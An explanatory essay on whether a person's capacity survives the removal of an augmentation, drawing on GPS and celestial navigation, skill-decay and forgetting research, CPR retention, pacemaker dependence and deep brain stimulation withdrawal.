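# Can augmentation be reversed without losing the capacity it replaced?

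## What does it mean to reverse an augmentation?

An augmentation is a device or system that does, or helps to do, something a person did or could learn to do unaided. Examples include pacemakers, calculators, satellite navigation, autopilots and AI writing assistants. Removal is any end to its use, whether the user switches it off, a surgeon takes it out, it breaks, or its supplier withdraws it. Unassisted performance is how well the person does the task without the aid. Whether an augmentation is reversible depends largely on how unassisted performance after removal compares with what it was before the augmentation.

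The US Navy faced this question with celestial navigation, which uses a sextant to measure the angles of stars and work out a ship's position. By 1995 the Global Positioning System (GPS) could locate a receiver to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant may get to within 1.5 miles. According to the Los Angeles Times article *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), the Naval Academy cut its required course in 1998 and the fleet ended all training in 2006. (The Academy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), says the Academy dropped the course in 2006.) The Academy resumed the lessons in 2015 because the Navy had begun to worry about cyberattacks on its electronic systems. "There's no backup," an officer in the Academy's navigation department told the newspaper. When an instructor asked a class of 20 midshipmen who had ever found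 their position by the stars, one raised a hand halfheartedly and another wavered, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016).

A crew can switch off a GPS receiver in seconds, reversing both the use of the device and its immediate effect, the position on the screen. But switching it off doesn't restore the crew's ability to find the ship's position without it. The Navy had to rebuild that ability, partly with materials from the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. At first, the new training was only three hours of class time within an existing course, by Arneson's account. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, Coast Guard policy requires proficiency in celestial navigation aboard ship, but most sextants get more attention during annual property inventories than from watch officers. A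 fallback is a way to continue work when the aid is absent or not trusted. It often consists of unassisted human judgment, so a sextant is a fallback only if somebody on board can use it.

### Two senses of "reversible"

The most careful analysis of what "reversible" means comes from medical debate over deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a chosen part of the brain. It is used to treat Parkinson's disease and, experimentally, some psychiatric disorders. Supporters often call it reversible because doctors can turn the current off, and for that reason prefer it to lesioning, which permanently destroys a small area of tissue. Critics answer that inserting the electrodes can damage tissue and that some effects continue after the current stops. In *No going back?*, the philosopher Jonathan Pugh (2019) accepts these criticisms but thinks a narrower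 claim of reversibility is still worth keeping.

Pugh defines a person's change from state S1 to state S2 as permanent if the person remains in S2 from then on and cannot return to S1. If the person can return to S1, the change is reversible in a weak sense, which Pugh calls reversibility *simpliciter*. "Full-blooded" reversibility also requires that someone have some control over whether and when the person is in each state.

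A cold is reversible *simpliciter* but not in the full-blooded sense. In *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery*, a blog version of the argument, Pugh imagines a friend telling a patient in bed that the effects of the cold are entirely reversible. The patient might reasonably ask for someone to reverse them now, but nobody can, and the patient has to wait for the immune system to clear the infection. A stimulation-dependent effect, meaning an effect of an implanted stimulator that lasts only while the device delivers current, is reversible in both senses.

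Any single effect of a procedure is either permanent or not. But a procedure has many effects, so its reversibility is a matter of degree, which depends on how many of them can be undone and how much those matter. Minor surgery leaves a permanent scar and an amputation permanently removes a limb, but it would be silly to weigh the two alike just because both are irreversible. Pugh also sets aside a trivial kind of permanence, which is that someone who has used a device for a year will always have done so.

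Pugh argues that control over a change matters, beyond the fact that the change is temporary, mainly because it supports autonomy. A patient who can stop a treatment can find out what it is like before settling on it. In one case he discusses, stimulation for Parkinson's disease relieved a man's movement problems but made him so manic that he could no longer decide for himself. When the current was off, he regained his competence but lost much of his movement. Because the doctors could switch off the mania, the man could make the choice himself, and he chose to continue stimulation in a psychiatric ward rather than live with physical disability in a nursing home. Pugh concedes that the argument is weaker on well-being alone. If a lesion worked equally well, a permanent benefit with no device to maintain would be better than one that stops with the current.

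The distinction gives a mixed answer when applied to skills. A navigator who has lost the use of the sextant can decide to start practising again, which is more control than anyone has over a cold, but the skill will not return immediately if the receiver fails. Someone else may also control when the augmentation is removed. In November 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare cut people off from ChatGPT in the middle of their work, leaving them unaided at a time they had not chosen. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as a sign of how far workers had come to rely on ChatGPT.

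### Four quantities

Four measurements of the same person on the same task keep these matters apart.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U0 | Unassisted performance before the aid arrived |
| A | Performance with the aid |
| U1 | Unassisted performance after removal |
| U* | The unassisted performance the person would have reached by then, had the aid never come |

In a hypothetical case, a worker scores 70 on a test of some task (U0), then adopts an aid and scores 90 with it (A). After a year the aid is removed and the worker scores 60 (U1). A year of ordinary practice without the aid would have raised the score to 75 (U*). The worker has therefore lost 10 points compared with the original score (U0 − U1), and 15 compared with the score that ordinary practice would have produced (U* − U1).

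If two weeks of practice bring the worker back to 70, the 10-point loss was recoverable, but a gap of 5 points to U* remains. If the worker originally needed eight weeks to climb from 60 to 70, relearning took six fewer weeks. Psychologists use the term "savings" for the time or practice spared when someone relearns a faded skill, compared with learning it the first time. Because of possible savings, a low U1 does not prove that none of the skill is left.

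The question of which loss is the real one parallels a philosophical dispute about harm. On the temporal account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than before, and on the counterfactual account, if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) defends the temporal account, arguing that the counterfactual one turns every missed benefit into a harm. In an example she takes from the literature, Batman means to give Robin a set of golf clubs but tries them out and keeps them, and Robin does not seem to have been harmed. By that reasoning, the 5 points between 70 and 75 are a benefit the worker never received. Someone deciding whether to adopt the aid still has good reason to count them, because only the comparison with U* isolates the aid's effect.

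Unruh also adds a non-comparative condition, under which a person who is badly off is in a harmed state whatever came before. She is writing about welfare, not skill, but a worker who serves as a fallback must also meet an absolute threshold. If a task is safe only when done by someone who scores at least 65, a worker who scores 60 cannot safely take over, whether or not they once scored 70.

### Why losing the help is not losing the ability

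On the day the worker loses the aid, their score drops by 30 points, from 90 (A) to 60. Twenty of those points, from A down to the worker's original unaided score of 70 (U0), were the benefit of the aid. If the score had fallen only to 70, the drop would still have been visible and unpleasant, but the worker's own capacity would have been the same as at the start. Only the 10 points below U0 are a loss relative to that starting capacity.

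In education research, *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, 1991) separated changes in performance that occur only while a person is using a tool from changes that are more general and last longer. The usual terms, given in Perkins (1993), are effects *with* a technology, which amplify a person's powers during use, and effects *of* a technology, which occur without it. The gap between A and U0 is an effect *with* the aid, and effects *of* the aid show up in U1.

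Research on practice supports the same caution. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) note that psychologists usually refuse to call a difference in performance learning unless it has some permanence, or survives the removal of whatever produced it. The review *Learning versus performance* (2015) describes performance during training as an often unreliable index of lasting learning. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, applies the point to doctors who work with AI, arguing that conditions that make learning effortful can also strengthen retention and that the aid may remove those conditions. A high A is thus compatible with a U1 above, at or below U0, so finding U1 requires testing without the aid.

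### Kinds of loss

Several different things can leave a person with a poor U1, and they call for different remedies.

Skill decay is the decline of a learned ability through lack of practice. It can happen without any aid, as when a surgeon stops performing an operation and gets worse at it. Deskilling is the loss of an ability the person already had, caused by reliance on an aid. Much of it presumably happens through decay, because people practise less when they use the aid. A common route to deskilling is cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. Deskilling may also involve more than forgetting. Greengrass suggests that a clinician used to step-by-step prompts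 may keep reasoning step by step after the prompts are gone, when planning ahead would work better.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability because an aid did the work that would have taught it. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls it upskilling inhibition. Most of Lieutenant Stayton's midshipmen were in this position because they had never learned star navigation. *AI as Teammate* regards deskilling as the easier problem, at least in principle, because the decline can be seen against an earlier record of competence and corrected by reinstating the practice that the aid displaced. A person who never learned the skill has no such record, and no earlier learning to make retraining faster.

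A disease can also advance while a device hides its symptoms. When the device stops, the patient is worse than before the implant, though the device may have done no damage. Invented scores show how the patterns differ:

| Case | U0 | U1 | U* | Change from the past | Gap to the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill decay that would have happened anyway | 70 | 60 | 60 | −10 | 0 |
| Deskilling | 70 | 60 | 75 | −10 | −15 |
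| Never-skilling | 20 | 25 | 60 | +5 | −35 |
| Disease progressing behind the device | 70 | 50 | 50 | −20 | 0 |

Never-skilling looks like a small improvement if you compare a person's scores only with their earlier ones. Decay that would have happened anyway and hidden disease produce the same pattern of scores, so no one can tell them apart from the scores alone.

Device dependence is missing from the table because it describes a consequence rather than a cause. A user is dependent on a device if removing it leaves them worse off than before they got it, or unable to function safely. Cardiologists can test for this directly. Grimm, Erdmann and colleagues (2024), in *Prognosis of pacing-dependent patients with cardiovascular implantable electronic devices*, lowered the pacing rate to 30 beats a minute for at least ten seconds, or briefly inhibited pacing, and watched for the heart's own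 rhythm. In 130 of 786 patients (17%), no rhythm of at least 30 beats a minute appeared. The figure depends on the test. *Pacemaker Dependency after Cardiac Surgery*, a systematic review, found that some studies lowered the rate to 30 beats a minute and others to 40, and that observation times ranged from 10 to 30 seconds.

The test also does not show that the pacemaker weakened the heart. Among the dependent patients, 73% had received their device for a serious block in the heart's electrical conduction, compared with 23% of the others. This suggests that much of the dependence came from the illness. Bőhm, Kiss and Duray (2014), in *Tachycardia-induced unexpected pacemaker behaviour*, describe a 67-year-old woman whose block was intermittent when she got her pacemaker. She later became dependent on it, which they attribute to her conduction disorder getting worse.

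### What each kind of study can compare

A before-and-after study measures U0 and U1. It can detect a loss against the past, but it doesn't provide U*, and its reliability depends on how similar the two occasions are. The best-known example in medicine used the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that experienced doctors' rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance became routine. Critics objected that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. If so, some of the fall was due to differences between the patients rather than a change in the doctors.

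To estimate U*, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the aid, and later test everyone unaided. The average score of the group that never had the aid estimates what the other group would have averaged without it. This estimate covers only the length of the study, and it applies only to the group, since nobody can observe U* for a single person. A no-AI baseline is also a demanding standard. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), on assistants built on large language models (LLMs), distinguishes preserving people's learning from raising their later unaided performance above that baseline, and calls the latter a further challenge.

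Studies of outages and withdrawals mostly compare A with U1. Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent LLM users in South Korea to work without the tools for four days. Participants worked more slowly, put tasks off and accepted rougher writing. The researchers interpreted these gaps as signs of reorganised work, not skill degradation. That may be right, but they had no measure of how the ten had worked before LLMs, and some participants' remarks suggest otherwise. One student said she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and did not think she could, which sounds like never-skilling.

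Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 was a larger test. Kreitmeir and Raschky followed 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports their finding that experienced developers' overall productivity did not change, apart from minor slowdowns in simple tasks such as debugging, while less experienced developers produced more and better work without the tool. *Beyond Code* (2025) stresses how short the period was. ChatGPT had also been public for only about five months, which left little time for anyone's skill to fade, so the result is better evidence of how much the tool was helping than of what long use does. No study can show whether a loss is recoverable unless the researchers let people practise and then test them again.

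## How fast do unused skills fade, and how fast do they return?

Forgetting research began with relearning. Around 1880 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited between about 20 minutes and 31 days, and then timed himself learning them again. If L is the time a person needs to learn a list and Lₜ is the time they need to relearn it after a delay t, the savings, as a share of the original time, are

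Q(t) = (L − Lₜ) / L

If a list takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn the next day, the savings are 5/25, or 20%. Ebbinghaus's savings were 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days, so most of the loss came early. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (2015), Murre and Dros repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject. His savings were similar to Ebbinghaus's for the first few days but fell to 4% at 31 days, or 14% after correcting for his slower learning as the weeks went on.

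In *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, Murre and Chessa (2022) show that savings, the share of the original learning time saved when relearning, can measure how much memory remains. Suppose that memory strength grows in proportion to learning time L, and that only a fraction f(t) remains after a delay t. Relearning the missing part then takes (1 − f(t)) × L, so savings equal f(t) however long the person first studied. Ebbinghaus's data fit this well. Each repetition took him about 40 seconds and shortened the next day's relearning by about 13 seconds, close to the third predicted from his one-day savings. But many practical skills improve quickly at first and then slowly, so their savings may not match the ability retained.

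### Two forgetting curves

Two equations for forgetting matter most here:

Exponential: R(t) = R₀ e^(−λt)

Power law: R(t) = R₀ (1 + μt)^(−a)

R(t) is how much skill a person retains at time t after the last practice, R₀ is how much they had at t = 0, and e is about 2.718. In the exponential, λ is the decay rate, and the half-life (the time it takes to lose half the skill) is ln 2/λ. In the power law, μ sets the time scale and *a* sets how steeply the curve falls.

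Under exponential decay, a person loses the same fraction of their remaining knowledge every month, whereas under a power law that fraction shrinks over time, so old knowledge fades more slowly than new. The table compares two hypothetical curves that both fall to 50% at six months (for the power law, μ = 1 per month and a = 0.356).

| Time since last practice | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
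| 1 month | 89% | 78% |
| 6 months | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 2 years | 6% | 32% |
| 10 years | under 0.001% | 18% |

Most of the evidence goes against the simple exponential. *On the Form of Forgetting* (Wixted and Ebbesen, 1991) found that a power law fit better than the exponential and four other forms in tests of word recall, face recognition and the memory of pigeons. *One Hundred Years of Forgetting* (Rubin and Wenzel, 1996) fitted 105 functions to 210 published data sets. The power law was among the four best, which were hard to tell apart. The simple exponential was not among them. However, as Murre and Dros discuss, averaging can change the shape of the curve. If some people forget faster than others, or some items are forgotten faster than others, the average falls steeply and then flattens, and it can look like a power law even if every individual curve is exponential.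 A group's curve is therefore an unreliable guide to when a particular person will fall below a standard.

### What the meta-analyses found

Job skills are very different from nonsense syllables. In 1998, Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and McNelly pooled 189 data points from 53 articles that measured performance before and after a period without practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports their results in standard deviations. A change of −1 means that the average person has dropped to a level that only 16% of people fell below at the end of training.

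| Time without use | Data points | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

In the usual summary, people lose almost nothing within a day and about 1.4 standard deviations after a year, but the measured loss doesn't grow steadily in between. It shrinks between the second week and the second month. Unused skills don't improve over that time, so the differences between intervals must partly reflect which tasks the researchers studied at each one. Half the data come from gaps in practice of a week or less.

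Performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and accuracy declined more than speed (−1.02 against −0.33). The meta-analysis found little sign that overlearning, or continuing to practise after reaching proficiency, protected a skill. But 87% of the studies did not report enough to judge how much overlearning there was, and a 1992 meta-analysis of overlearning had found a moderate benefit (0.63).

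Measured retention also depends on the kind of test, since people can usually recognise more than they can recall. AFT's *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* describes students who recognised 80% of a course's concepts and names after three months and 65% after three years. Tatel excludes recognition tests from his analysis because recognising the correct action doesn't show that a person can perform it.

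Tatel also reran the 1998 analysis on procedural skills alone (learned actions with a physical component). The loss of accuracy within a week shrank from −1.01 to −0.13, perhaps because the original had included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found a milder loss in workplace training, averaging 0.38 across 111 results, with no clear linear relation to the length of disuse.

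*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of Tatel's work, is the largest analysis, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It measures loss relative to what people had gained from training. Without use, half the gain in accuracy was gone after about 6.5 months, half the gain in speed after about 13 months, and half the gain on measures that mix the two after about 11 months.

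Tatel's dissertation extends the same straight lines until the whole gain disappears, which happens after roughly 15 months for accuracy and 27 for speed. These estimates deserve little trust, because only 14 of the 493 retention intervals were longer than a year and a straight line must reach zero, whereas most forgetting curves flatten out. The lines may also underestimate early losses. People did better after the gap than before it in 378 of 1,352 results, and Tatel suspects that many tests gave them time to relearn during the test itself.

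### Resuscitation

Many people learn cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), but few use it often. *Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator* tested laypeople three months after a course. Just under 11% passed, but the average participant still performed 13 or 14 of the 17 component skills adequately. In *Knowledge and psychomotor skills of nursing students in North Cyprus*, the average score fell from 18.4 out of 21 one month after training to 13.8 after six months. The share of students who pressed on the chest with the right force fell from 89% to 50%.

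Skills appear to fade more slowly in some other studies. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training*, a meta-analysis, found that pupils kept their skills for at least two to four months, with no statistically significant decline. *The Effect of "Online–Simulation–Bedside" Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* cites a study of 205 medical students whose average retention was 90% after one month, 74% after 18 months, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42. But Tatel cites another study in which only 5% of medical students passed a first-aid and life-support test two years after certification.

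Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the tests were scored. An average score gives credit for every step a rescuer still does correctly, but a rescuer who gets a few essential steps wrong can fail a pass-or-fail test. The pass-or-fail result is usually the relevant one for a skill kept as a fallback.

### What a bad first attempt proves

Someone who fails such a test may still have much of the skill. Tatel recounts early experiments in which psychologists trained themselves or a few colleagues to type or juggle and then stopped. One of them, Hill, learned to type over five months of daily practice and tested himself again after 25 years and after 50, when he was over 80. The first attempts after these long gaps were usually worse than the last attempts before them, but relearning took less time than the original learning. Murre and Dros point out that relearning can be faster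 even for material that a person can neither recall nor recognise.

Some knowledge hardly needs relearning. In *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested 733 people on Spanish they had learned at school up to 50 years earlier. Most had barely used it since, and the level of their original training predicted how much they retained. Arnould's entry *permastore effect*, in the terminology database Loterre, divides the forgetting curve into rapid loss for about six years, a long stable stretch, and a late decline that may reflect the age of the people tested. Bahrick named the stable part "permastore", after permafrost. Vocabulary and grammar are not motor skills, but the finding is hard to reconcile with any forgetting curve that reaches zero within a few years.

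Savings help a lot when an organisation has time to retrain people. Relearning takes (1 − Q) × L, so a procedure that took ten hours to learn, with savings of 80%, takes two hours to relearn. In an emergency there is no time for that. Tatel compares CPR with riding a bicycle after many years. The rider wobbles but soon recovers, usually without harm, whereas the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives.

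### How often would someone have to practise?

Suppose a skill decays exponentially with a half-life of six months. The figure is only illustrative, though it happens to be near the 6.5 months in which people lost half their gain in accuracy. The fraction left after t months is 2^(−t/6), and it reaches 80% when

t = 6 × log₂(1/0.8) = 6 × 0.322 ≈ 1.9 months

Staying above 80% therefore takes a session about every 1.9 months, or just over six a year, if each session fully restores the skill. Staying above 90% would take a session every 0.9 months, and staying above 70% would take one every 3.1 months.

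The schedule depends on the shape of the curve as well as the half-life. The power-law curve in the earlier table also falls to 50% after six months, but it reaches 80% after only 26 days because it falls faster at the start.

Fewer sessions are needed if each refresher slows later decay. If every session made the half-life 1.5 times as long (another invented number), the gaps between sessions would grow from 1.9 months to 2.9, 4.3 and 6.5, and the first two years would take four sessions instead of twelve.

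Some evidence supports the idea. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a systematic review, found that people retained CPR better after spaced training than after a single session, although many of the follow-ups were short and several studies had a considerable risk of bias. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* summarises a trial of 87 paediatric healthcare providers, in which those offered CPR practice at least monthly did better after a year than those given traditional training. Tatel found that even occasional chances to perform a task were associated with slower loss of accuracy. None of these studies gives a growth factor for the formula, so a training manager would have to check the longer gaps by testing people.

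### Is it still disuse if an aid does the task?

Nearly all these studies follow people who stopped doing a task altogether, whereas people who use an aid often still watch the task, check it and operate the aid. Whether that makes a difference depends partly on why skills fade. Tatel describes two long-standing explanations. The first is that memory traces weaken without use, in which case an aid does harm simply by displacing practice. The second is that newly learned skills interfere with the retrieval of old ones, in which case what the user does instead matters a good deal.

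Watching a task seems to preserve some of the skill. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, trained 192 people for about 17 hours on a naval warfare simulation and tested them after eight weeks without practice. During the break, some watched videos of good and bad performance. The videos helped them adapt the skill to new demands, but it was spacing out the original training that improved retention. However, the videos were chosen to teach and included mistakes. A person who glances at an aid that nearly always works sees far less of how the task can go wrong.

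Operating an aid may erode the old skill more than watching it does. *Watch and Learn* (Larssen, Ong and Hodges, 2012) notes that physically practising a second, conflicting movement task impairs retention of the first, while earlier evidence suggests that watching the second task does not. A user who learns new routines around an aid could therefore lose more of the old skill than someone who took a break. Skill loss may also differ between parts of one job. The pilots in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* kept most of their manual control but had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying.

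A trial that only compares people working with and without an aid cannot separate the effect of disuse from the aid's other effects. Researchers would need a third group, trained to the same standard and then kept away from the task. The gap between that group and the people who kept working unaided would measure the effect of disuse alone. If the aid's users did better than the group kept away, staying involved in the task had preserved some of the skill. If they did worse, the aid had done harm beyond the lost practice.

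## What happens when a brain stimulator is switched off or removed?

A brain stimulator sends current into the tissue that controls movement or mood, so over years it may change that tissue as well as displace practice. When the current stops, some patients with Parkinson's disease fall dangerously ill within days, while some with dystonia, another movement disorder, keep their improvement for months or years.

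### How the device works

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a battery-powered pulse generator, usually placed in the upper chest, sends pulses through wires under the skin to electrodes in the brain. In Parkinson's disease, the electrodes usually go into the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus, two parts of the network that controls movement. A common setting is 130 pulses a second, each lasting 60 millionths of a second.

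Parkinson's disease gradually destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical needed for normal movement. Patients become slow and stiff, and many develop a tremor. The main drug, levodopa, replaces some of the missing dopamine, but its effect becomes uneven over the years. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) smooths out these swings and lets many patients take less medication, but it does not cure the disease. *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome* (Azar, Jaber and colleagues, 2022) calls the exact mechanism of DBS an enigma.

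A brain stimulator's battery eventually runs down. Medtronic's *Replacing your device* gives an average life of more than three years for one model and 15 years for a rechargeable one, after which a surgeon has to replace the generator. Patients have to charge the rechargeable kind for 15 to 25 minutes a day or 90 minutes a week, according to a German guideline presented in *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* (Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger, 2024). Elderly patients with cognitive impairment sometimes forget to charge it.

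A patient with a stimulator may differ from the same patient before surgery for three reasons. Some effects are stimulation-dependent, and so reversible in Pugh's "full-blooded" sense. The operation itself can cause bleeding, stroke, infection or seizures, as Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access*. Long stimulation may also reorganise the brain. Switching off the current removes only the stimulation-dependent effects. The effects of surgery should already be present before the current is first turned on, whereas reorganisation should build up over months or years of use.

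### Withdrawal syndrome

When deep brain stimulation (DBS) stops, the symptoms of Parkinson's disease usually return. Some patients who have had stimulation for a long time develop DBS withdrawal syndrome, which Pötter-Nerger and colleagues define as a potentially life-threatening condition that begins within hours to days of the device failing.

The patient first becomes slow and rigid. According to the review *DBS withdrawal syndrome in Parkinson's disease* (2024), they may then lose the ability to move, speak and swallow. Someone who cannot swallow cannot take tablets, and may inhale food or saliva and develop pneumonia. Fever, confusion and unstable blood pressure can follow. Muscle tissue may also break down and damage the kidneys. Levodopa does little at this point, and the effective treatment is to restart the stimulation. In one group of patients that the guideline cites, movement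 kept worsening to the most severe stage of the disease despite more than 3 grams of medication a day.

Azar and colleagues describe a 76-year-old woman who arrived at hospital after four days of fever and confusion. Her stimulator, implanted nine years earlier, still had its original battery. Her doctors suspected pneumonia and gave her antibiotics for nearly a week without success. On day 6 they raised her levodopa dose, which did not help either. On day 9 a surgeon replaced the generator, and she began to improve within hours. Her fever was gone the next day, and she left for a rehabilitation centre on day 14.

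Their table of published cases contains 11 people, including this woman, who fell ill after their stimulation stopped. Eight recovered, all after doctors restored the current. Of the three who died, two never got a new generator, and the third got one late because his doctors feared bleeding. This suggests that delay is dangerous, although the patients whose surgery was delayed may also have been the sickest.

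After removing an infected system, surgeons normally wait six weeks to three months before implanting another, so that the infection does not spread to the new device. Pötter-Nerger and colleagues report on five patients with withdrawal syndrome whose surgeons waited only 23 days on average and put the new generator on the other side of the chest. All five survived and regained their independence in daily life, with no new infection a year later. Under the guideline, early reimplantation is acceptable for such patients.

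### How often does it happen?

Doctors write case reports about the patients who fall ill, so these reports cannot show what usually happens when a stimulator is switched off or removed. In *DBS Withdrawal Syndrome in Advanced Parkinson's Disease*, a case series from Istanbul, Omercikoglu Ozden, Irmak and Gunal (2025) warned of a high risk of serious illness and death. A year later, two of these neurologists and their colleagues reviewed everyone who had received DBS for Parkinson's disease at the centres they studied, and found milder outcomes overall.

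*Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* (Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 210 patients. Stimulation had stopped unexpectedly in 28 of them, usually because of a flat battery. Three of the 28 (10.7%) needed intensive care. All three had advanced disease, but their ages ranged from 31 to 73. Most of the other 25 stayed stable or got worse only temporarily.

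A 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 28 runs from about 2% to 28%, so the true risk is very uncertain. The paper does not report how long the 28 patients went without stimulation. Patients whose batteries are replaced by the next morning have little time to develop the syndrome, so a low rate could reflect quick surgery as much as natural resilience. The study set out to find what protects some patients, but it mainly compared people whose stimulation stopped with people whose stimulation did not, which can show who is likely to have a flat battery but not who is likely to fall ill after one.

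Longer interruptions look more dangerous. Pötter-Nerger and colleagues describe a German series of 434 patients, in which doctors removed parts of the system from 15 because of infection, leaving them without stimulation for two to three months. Twelve managed to wait at home, despite severe movement problems. The other three developed withdrawal syndrome, and two of them died. Both deaths are among the three in Azar's table. Infection may have contributed to these outcomes, since it can itself cause a crisis in Parkinson's disease.

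### Dependence or hidden disease?

Two main hypotheses could explain why a patient might be worse off after stimulation ends than before it began. The "dependency" hypothesis is that years of stimulation change the movement network so that it no longer works properly when the current stops. Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues list possible mechanisms, including a loss of sensitivity in the dopamine pathways and harmful rewiring. The rival hypothesis is that the disease kept progressing while the device masked its symptoms, so the patient can't return to their earlier state.

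Under both explanations, a patient's movement can be worse after stimulation stops than it was before the implant. If hidden disease is the whole explanation, the patient should move as well as they would have by now without the implant, given the same medication. If the brain has become dependent on stimulation, they should move worse than that.

Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues consider their results consistent with dependency, suggesting that only a minority of patients become extremely dependent. But the results would be equally consistent with a minority having severe hidden disease. The usual risk factors do not distinguish between these explanations either. The guideline lists more than 15 years of disease and more than five years of stimulation, but every year with an implant is also another year of Parkinson's.

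The three severe cases in the 2026 study do not fit either explanation well. These patients had had Parkinson's disease for 10 to 13 years and stimulation for two to seven, while the median disease duration among all 28 patients was 20.5 years. Unless the paper counts these durations from different starting dates, the three had had the disease for less time than most of the other patients. Three cases are too few to disprove the risk factors, but they show that patients with a shorter history can also become severely ill.

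People with Parkinson's disease can stop responding to levodopa even if they have never had a stimulator, so losing the response after stimulation stops does not by itself show dependency. About 0.3% of people with the disease have an akinetic crisis each year, with severe rigidity, fever and temporary resistance to levodopa. The triggers include infections and changes in medication, and between 4% and 23% of patients die. In the cases where surgeons removed an infected generator, the infection and the loss of stimulation could both have contributed to the poor response.

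Patients recover quickly when doctors restart stimulation, which shows that the missing current was important, but both explanations predict that. Kadowaki and colleagues, whose report Azar and colleagues summarise, treated a man whose stimulation made him manic. Each time they switched it off, the mania disappeared and the withdrawal syndrome began. A lower voltage eventually prevented both. His case shows how closely the crisis can follow the loss of current, and that lowering the voltage may be an alternative to switching the stimulator off, but it cannot show why he needed the current.

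To separate the explanations, researchers could randomly assign similar patients to early or delayed implantation. Just before the delayed group had surgery, they could briefly stop the early group's stimulation under supervision and compare both groups' movement on equivalent medication. The delayed group would give an estimate of U*. If the early group moved worse, something about the implant would have added to the effects of the disease. To distinguish the effects of current from those of surgery, researchers would need a third group whose implants stayed off, and few patients would agree to leave them off for long.

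Tracking patients' movement after stimulation stops could also help distinguish dependence from hidden disease progression. If a patient's brain has adapted to the current, it may gradually readapt, so their movement should improve over weeks without stimulation. There is no reason to expect this recovery if the disease has progressed while stimulation masked the symptoms. Doctors could test this without switching off anyone's device for research, by repeatedly assessing patients who are already waiting for a new system after an infection. For now, hidden progression is the safer assumption, because DBS does not cure Parkinson's disease and patients often keep the device for many years. It is still unclear whether dependence also contributes to their symptoms when stimulation stops.

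### Benefits that outlast the current

Dystonia causes involuntary muscle contractions that twist the body into abnormal positions. When doctors treat it by stimulating the globus pallidus, jerky movements often improve quickly but fixed postures take weeks or months, according to the review *Evidence of Neuroplastic Changes after Transcranial Magnetic, Electric, and Deep Brain Stimulation*. Most symptoms of Parkinson's disease, by contrast, improve almost at once. *How Many Types of Dystonia?* interprets the slow response in dystonia as a sign that the brain is reorganising, gradually losing faulty patterns of movement and re-establishing normal ones.

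If so, some of the benefit should remain when the current stops. Ruge, Cif and colleagues (2011), in *Shaping reversibility?*, tested this in ten patients with the same genetic form of dystonia who had all received stimulation for at least four and a half years. After two days without it, their symptoms were no worse on average. But individual results varied widely, so the average doesn't reliably predict what would happen to any one patient.

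The researchers also used magnetic pulses to measure how readily connections in the brain changed. Patients with more of this plasticity during stimulation kept more of their benefit afterwards, and their devices tended to use less current. Ruge and colleagues suggest that doctors might be able to choose settings that make the benefit last, but the study did not test this. Although the patients moved better, stimulation had not simply returned their brains to normal. On average, they showed almost no plasticity response, unlike both healthy people and people with untreated dystonia.

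Other patients lose the benefit quickly. Grabli, Ewenczyk and colleagues found in *Interruption of deep brain stimulation of the globus pallidus* that the average movement score, where higher is worse, doubled from 24.3 to 48.9 within 48 hours of switching the stimulator off. The score returned to its earlier level within ten hours of switching it back on. Length of treatment may partly explain why these results differ from Ruge's. The neuroplasticity review reports that symptoms can return rapidly if stimulation stops in the first years, but sometimes stay away after long use.

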